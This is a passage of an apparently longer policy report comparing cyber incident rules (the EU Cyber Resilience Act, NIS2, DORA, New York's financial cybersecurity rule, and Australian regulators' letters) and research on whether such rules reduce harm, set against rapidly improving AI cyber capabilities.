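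The more demanding duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) start on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to design products securely and fix vulnerabilities through updates during a support period. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) explains that until then, the CRA requires a company to report an exploited flaw but doesn't strictly require it to fix the flaw.

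The highest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Lawyers disagree about when authorities can impose these fines. Mondaq's *It’s LIVE* (2026) advises that authorities could enforce the reporting duty from its first day. But the text of the law, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 71 Entry into force and application*, applies early only the reporting article and a chapter on the bodies that assess products. The article on fines is not included, and Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER VII* marks it as applicable from December 2027. The wording seems to support the later date, so a company that ignores the 24-hour deadline this winter may face no fine under the CRA, though other laws could still apply.

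### What organisations that run software must do

NIS2, an EU directive on network security, covers medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including hospitals, energy companies and the contractors that run other firms' IT. These organisations must take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures, check their suppliers and report significant incidents. National authorities can fine the most important organisations up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

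EU countries had to write NIS2 into national law by 17 October 2024. Most were late, and the following month the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27. A hospital's legal duties in 2025 therefore depended on which country it was in.

DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, has applied directly in every member state since 17 January 2025. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to test their systems, report major incidents and write certain rights into contracts with IT suppliers. EU supervisors can also oversee suppliers that the financial system depends on. In November 2025 they named 19 such suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

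New York introduced its cybersecurity rule for financial firms in 2017 and tightened it in 2023. The last of the new requirements, including multi-factor authentication for almost all access, took effect in November 2025. Each year the chief executive and the head of security must sign a statement that the firm complied, or admit where it didn't. The Department of Financial Services has repeatedly enforced the rule. PayPal, for example, paid $2 million in January 2025 after criminals got hold of customers' Social Security numbers.

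### One critical flaw and its deadlines

Suppose the hospital group and a bank, both in the EU, use the same remote-access program. The bank also has a New York-licensed branch. A security researcher tells the program's maker about a critical flaw but has seen no attacks that exploit it.

At this point, the CRA requires no report, however serious the flaw. The maker could choose to warn the authorities anyway, but the EU's new reporting platform cannot yet accept voluntary reports, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026).

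Three weeks later, a customer sends the maker evidence that attackers are using the flaw. The reporting period starts once an initial assessment gives the maker "a reasonable degree of certainty", according to Commission guidance quoted in Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). If the maker reaches that point at noon on Monday, it must send an early warning by noon on Tuesday and a fuller notification by noon on Thursday. Both go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. If the maker publishes a patch 30 days later, it then has 14 days to file a final report.

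The maker also has to tell affected users how to protect themselves, but the law sets no fixed deadline for that. On Monday night the attackers use the flaw to encrypt the hospital group's records. The group discovers this at 7 a.m. on Tuesday, possibly before hearing from the maker. It must send its own early warning by 7 a.m. on Wednesday and may also have to notify its patients and the data protection authority.

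The bank spots an intrusion at 10 a.m. on Tuesday and classifies it as major at 3 p.m. Under DORA, its first report is due within four hours, by 7 p.m. If the bank had taken longer to classify the intrusion, the report would have been due by 10 a.m. on Wednesday at the latest.

| Who reports | What triggers the duty | First report due | Who receives it | Who can punish failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
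| Program's maker (CRA) | Reliable evidence that attackers are exploiting the flaw | 24 hours | National response team and ENISA | National market surveillance authority |
| Hospital group (NIS2) | A significant incident | 24 hours | National response team or authority | National cybersecurity authority |
| Bank (DORA) | A major incident | 4 hours after classifying it, and within 24 hours of noticing it | Financial supervisor | Financial supervisor |
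| Hospital group and bank (GDPR, the EU's data protection law) | A breach that puts people's data at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority | Data protection authority |
| Bank's New York branch (state rule) | A reportable cybersecurity incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Department of Financial Services |
| AI developer (AI Act) | A serious incident involving its model | Two to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | AI Office | European Commission |

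The AI developer may never find out that it has something to report. If the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own computers, only they would know which one.

These reports will rarely come in time to protect the first victim, because some ARTEX intrusions reached privileged access in under three hours and the shortest fixed deadline in the table is four hours. They could help protect later victims, since the national response team passes the maker's warning to other countries where the product is sold. But the team can delay sharing it on security grounds, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Reporting also takes up engineers' time, and Dan Jones of the security vendor Tanium points out in *Cyber resilience reporting* that those who write the 24-hour notice are often the ones trying to fix the flaw.

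### What the laws leave out

The largest gap is before the first attack. The maker in the example could do nothing about a critical flaw for three weeks without breaking the CRA, and the hospital group couldn't protect itself from a flaw it had never heard of. The gap exists because a central list of unpatched flaws would be very valuable to an attacker, and a duty to report every serious flaw could overwhelm the authorities now that AI finds so many. From December 2027, the duty to fix vulnerabilities should narrow this gap.

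Some suppliers are outside the CRA altogether. A cloud service that customers log into generally doesn't count as a product, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). NIS2 covers many cloud companies, but it regulates how they protect their operations rather than the quality of the software they sell. The foundations that look after open-source projects will have to report from December 2027, but the CRA exempts them from fines. That is sensible for volunteers, but it also means that only a company that builds a widely used open-source program into a product can be fined for leaving it unrepaired.

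Werry and colleagues note that authorities usually don't publish CRA notifications. The hospital group therefore couldn't use them to compare suppliers. The EU's public vulnerability database will list reported flaws once a fix exists, but only if the manufacturer agrees.

People who suffer the harm also have few ways to recover their losses. The fines go to governments. Patients whose records leaked can claim compensation under the GDPR. A new EU product liability law, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026, makes it easier to sue the maker of defective software. That law covers injuries, damaged property and lost personal data, but not a hospital's lost income. Harshvardhan Pandit, an AI researcher quoted by ZDFheute, says that when an AI agent carries out an attack, it isn't always clear whether its developer or its user is liable.

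Regulators also depend heavily on what companies tell them. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), signatories complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to check claims about computing use and test results itself. ENISA does test the most important models, but it had to wait months for access because the US briefly stopped their export, according to ZDFheute.

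The UK has a larger gap. It has no law equivalent to the AI Act's duties on frontier models, and Jones reports that its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still before the House of Lords in early November.

### How Australian supervisors acted without a new law

Two Australian regulators responded to frontier AI within weeks, using powers they already had. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) licenses financial services firms.

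On 30 April, APRA (2026) wrote to every firm it regulates. It had examined a group of large firms in late 2025 and found that their patching schedules didn't always keep up with new threats. Boards relied too much on vendor presentations, and few firms had tested what they would do if an important AI supplier failed. APRA told firms to patch promptly, map their AI suppliers and have a fallback wherever AI supports a critical operation. It set no deadline in days but warned that it would take enforcement action where appropriate.

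APRA presented its letter on AI as an application of its existing standards. In *APRA's AI letter*, the law firm Clayton Utz says the letter goes "materially beyond" those standards. A firm could argue that a letter can't create a new duty, but few banks would want to test that against their own regulator. APRA can also impose sanctions without going to court. After hackers stole data on 9.7 million people from the health insurer Medibank in 2022, APRA made the company hold an extra A$250 million in capital.

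ASIC's *Open letter to AFS licensees and market participants* (2026) followed on 8 May. It lists 12 steps, most of them familiar, such as reducing exposure to untrusted networks and reviewing who has access. More usefully, ASIC told boards to ask for evidence, including test results and audit findings, instead of relying on assurances. It also asked firms to show the letter to their boards.

The Federal Court ordered FIIG Securities, a bond dealer, to pay A$2.5 million for failing to protect its clients from cyber threats for more than four years. ASIC could cite the case to show that it was serious. *The clock is at a minute to midnight* (Steenkamp, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) reports that the case relied on the general duties of a licence holder, not on a detailed cyber rule.

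In June and July, APRA and ASIC held nine meetings with more than 380 organisations, including some suppliers they don't regulate. *Insights from the APRA-ASIC Industry Roundtables* (2026) reports that larger firms shared advice and resources with smaller ones. In the same report, the two regulators tell firms worried about competition law to ask the competition regulator for an exemption before they coordinate. A QuiltWorks insurer that wanted to agree on security conditions with its rivals would need that kind of exemption, which only a public authority can give.

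None of this shows that Australian firms are now safer. The regulators' report records what participants said in meetings, and firms have a strong incentive to sound well prepared in front of their regulators.

### What notification laws did to identity theft

The best evidence on whether cyber rules reduce harm comes from US state laws that make companies tell people when their data has leaked. States adopted these laws at different times from 2003 onwards, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet.

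*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, estimated the laws' effect from identity theft reports made to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009, adjusting for lasting differences between states and for national trends. It found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Since breaches caused at most about 35% of known identity theft, the laws probably reduced all identity theft by no more than about 2%, or at most about 200 cases a year in a state with 10,000.

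The study may understate the benefit, because people who receive a warning are more likely to notice fraud and report it. But in a later paper, *Do U.S. State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Brad Greenwood and Paul Vaaler looked at the laws that states passed between 2003 and 2018. They found no fall in the number or size of breaches after a state passed a law, and no fall in the misuse of stolen data over the longer term. They say their results are precise enough that a large undetected benefit is unlikely.

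Notification laws mostly take effect after a breach, so they are only a partial guide to rules that require security in advance. Evidence on specific controls is also mixed. Many states don't require a company to notify anyone if the lost data was encrypted, which gives companies a strong reason to encrypt. But *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011), a study of US hospitals by Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker, found no fall in publicised data losses at hospitals that used encryption software. Losses from insider fraud and missing equipment were higher at those hospitals.

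Security measures can also hurt the people they are supposed to protect. Sung Choi, Eric Johnson and Christoph Lehmann (2019) followed US hospitals after data breaches, when hospitals usually tighten security and regulators often investigate. Patients with suspected heart attacks waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for an electrocardiogram, and the share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days rose by up to 0.36 percentage points. Extra logins and new procedures probably slowed the staff. The study can't prove this, and a breach may disrupt a hospital in other ways. But a regulator that counted only stolen records would miss this kind of harm.

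### What official reviews of network-security rules found

NIS2 replaced a 2016 EU directive that the Commission had criticised in its reviews. Under the older directive, each country decided which organisations provided an essential service. In 2019 the Commission reported that the number ranged from 20 in one country to 10,897 in another. Its 2020 assessment found that companies' resilience was still too low and varied a lot between countries, and that there was little enforcement.

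The Commission expected NIS2 to do better. It estimated that companies new to the rules would spend up to 22% more on IT security in the first years, and that incidents would cost €118 billion less over ten years. The estimated savings are a forecast made before the law existed. They depend on the extra spending preventing incidents, which the Commission has not yet shown that it did.

The UK reviewed its version of the 2016 rules in 2020 and 2022. In the second review, just over half of the operators of essential services said they had updated or strengthened their policies since the rules took effect in 2018. This is some evidence that the law changed behaviour, but policies are easier to change than networks, and the review did not compare the operators with similar unregulated firms. The rules also required operators to report an incident only if it significantly disrupted a service,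 so an attacker could spend months inside a power company's network and steal data without the incident appearing in the statistics.

ENISA's 2026 assessment shows that official scores can differ widely from everyday security. EU countries averaged 71.53 out of 100 on its general index, and 89.91 for important organisations' management of supplier security. But in a separate survey, 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, and 43% had gone a full year without a cybersecurity assessment, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). These providers run other organisations' computers, so their delays put many customers at risk. Many providers were still patching slowly after NIS2 had been in force for two years, though the survey doesn't show what they would have done without it.

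### What is known about New York's rule

Most of the evidence on New York's cybersecurity rule is about compliance rather than harm, although its detailed requirements, specialist regulator and long list of penalties should make it a good test of whether binding rules reduce harm. In 2021 the broker National Securities paid $3 million after the state's Department of Financial Services found that it lacked full multi-factor authentication, had failed to report two breaches and had wrongly certified that it complied. The case shows that the department catches some false certifications, but not how many it misses.

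There seems to be no convincing published estimate of the effect of New York's rule on losses. Large financial firms also answer to federal regulators and often apply one security policy across the country, so simply comparing New York with other states would probably understate the effect.

The department could do a better study with its own records. Firms with fewer than 20 staff, less than $7.5 million in annual revenue or less than $15 million in assets are exempt from many of the security requirements but must still report incidents. Researchers could compare firms just above these limits with firms just below them. If the rule works, the larger firms should have fewer incidents than their size would predict. Both groups have the same reporting duty, so the comparison would avoid the problem that makes QuiltWorks hard to evaluate. The main difficulty would be finding enough firms close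 to the limits.

Binding rules have only a slightly better record of reducing losses than cyber insurance does. Their clearer advantage is that they can produce the data needed to determine whether losses fall.

### Whether the law is too slow for frontier AI

The Commission proposed the CRA in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The law entered into force in December 2024, according to Clifford Chance's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). Its first duty on manufacturers applied in September 2026, four years after the proposal, and the rest of the law will apply 15 months later.

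In the four years from 2022, AI went from being little use to an attacker to taking over AISI's hardened test network. AISI has two estimates of how long it takes for the length of cyber tasks AI can complete to double: eight months and 4.7 months. Both are too recent to apply to 2022 with any confidence, but even the slower rate would mean a 64-fold increase over four years. For the last 15 months before the CRA applies in full, they imply a further increase of roughly four to nine times. If a legislature wrote rules for specific AI abilities, the models it had in mind would be out of use by the time the rules applied.

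The speed of lawmaking matters less for a duty that doesn't depend on what AI can do. The CRA requires a manufacturer to report an exploited flaw whether a person or a model found it, so that duty isn't out of date even though it wasn't written with frontier models in mind. NIS2's demand for "appropriate and proportionate" measures can also become stricter without a new vote. Taking three months to patch a critical flaw was hard to defend in 2022 and would be much harder to defend now.

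Regulators can then explain what such a duty currently requires. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. CrowdStrike launched QuiltWorks 16 days later, APRA sent its letter after 23 days, and ASIC did so after 31. Where a broad duty was already in law, regulators therefore responded about as quickly as the industry. The CRA works similarly. The Commission's July 2026 guidance clarified when a manufacturer becomes "aware" of an attack, though it isn't binding.

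Under a flexible rule such as "patch promptly," a firm can't be sure whether a week is soon enough, and it may find out only when a court decides years later. FIIG's failures ended in 2023, and its penalty came in 2026. A fixed deadline, like those in CISA's directive, is easier to follow and enforce but needs frequent revision, which is a good reason to let the regulator set it.

Fast guidance also reaches only firms that a regulator already supervises. APRA could write to every Australian bank within a month because Parliament had put the banks under its authority long before. No Australian regulator had comparable authority over the developers of the models that prompted the letter.
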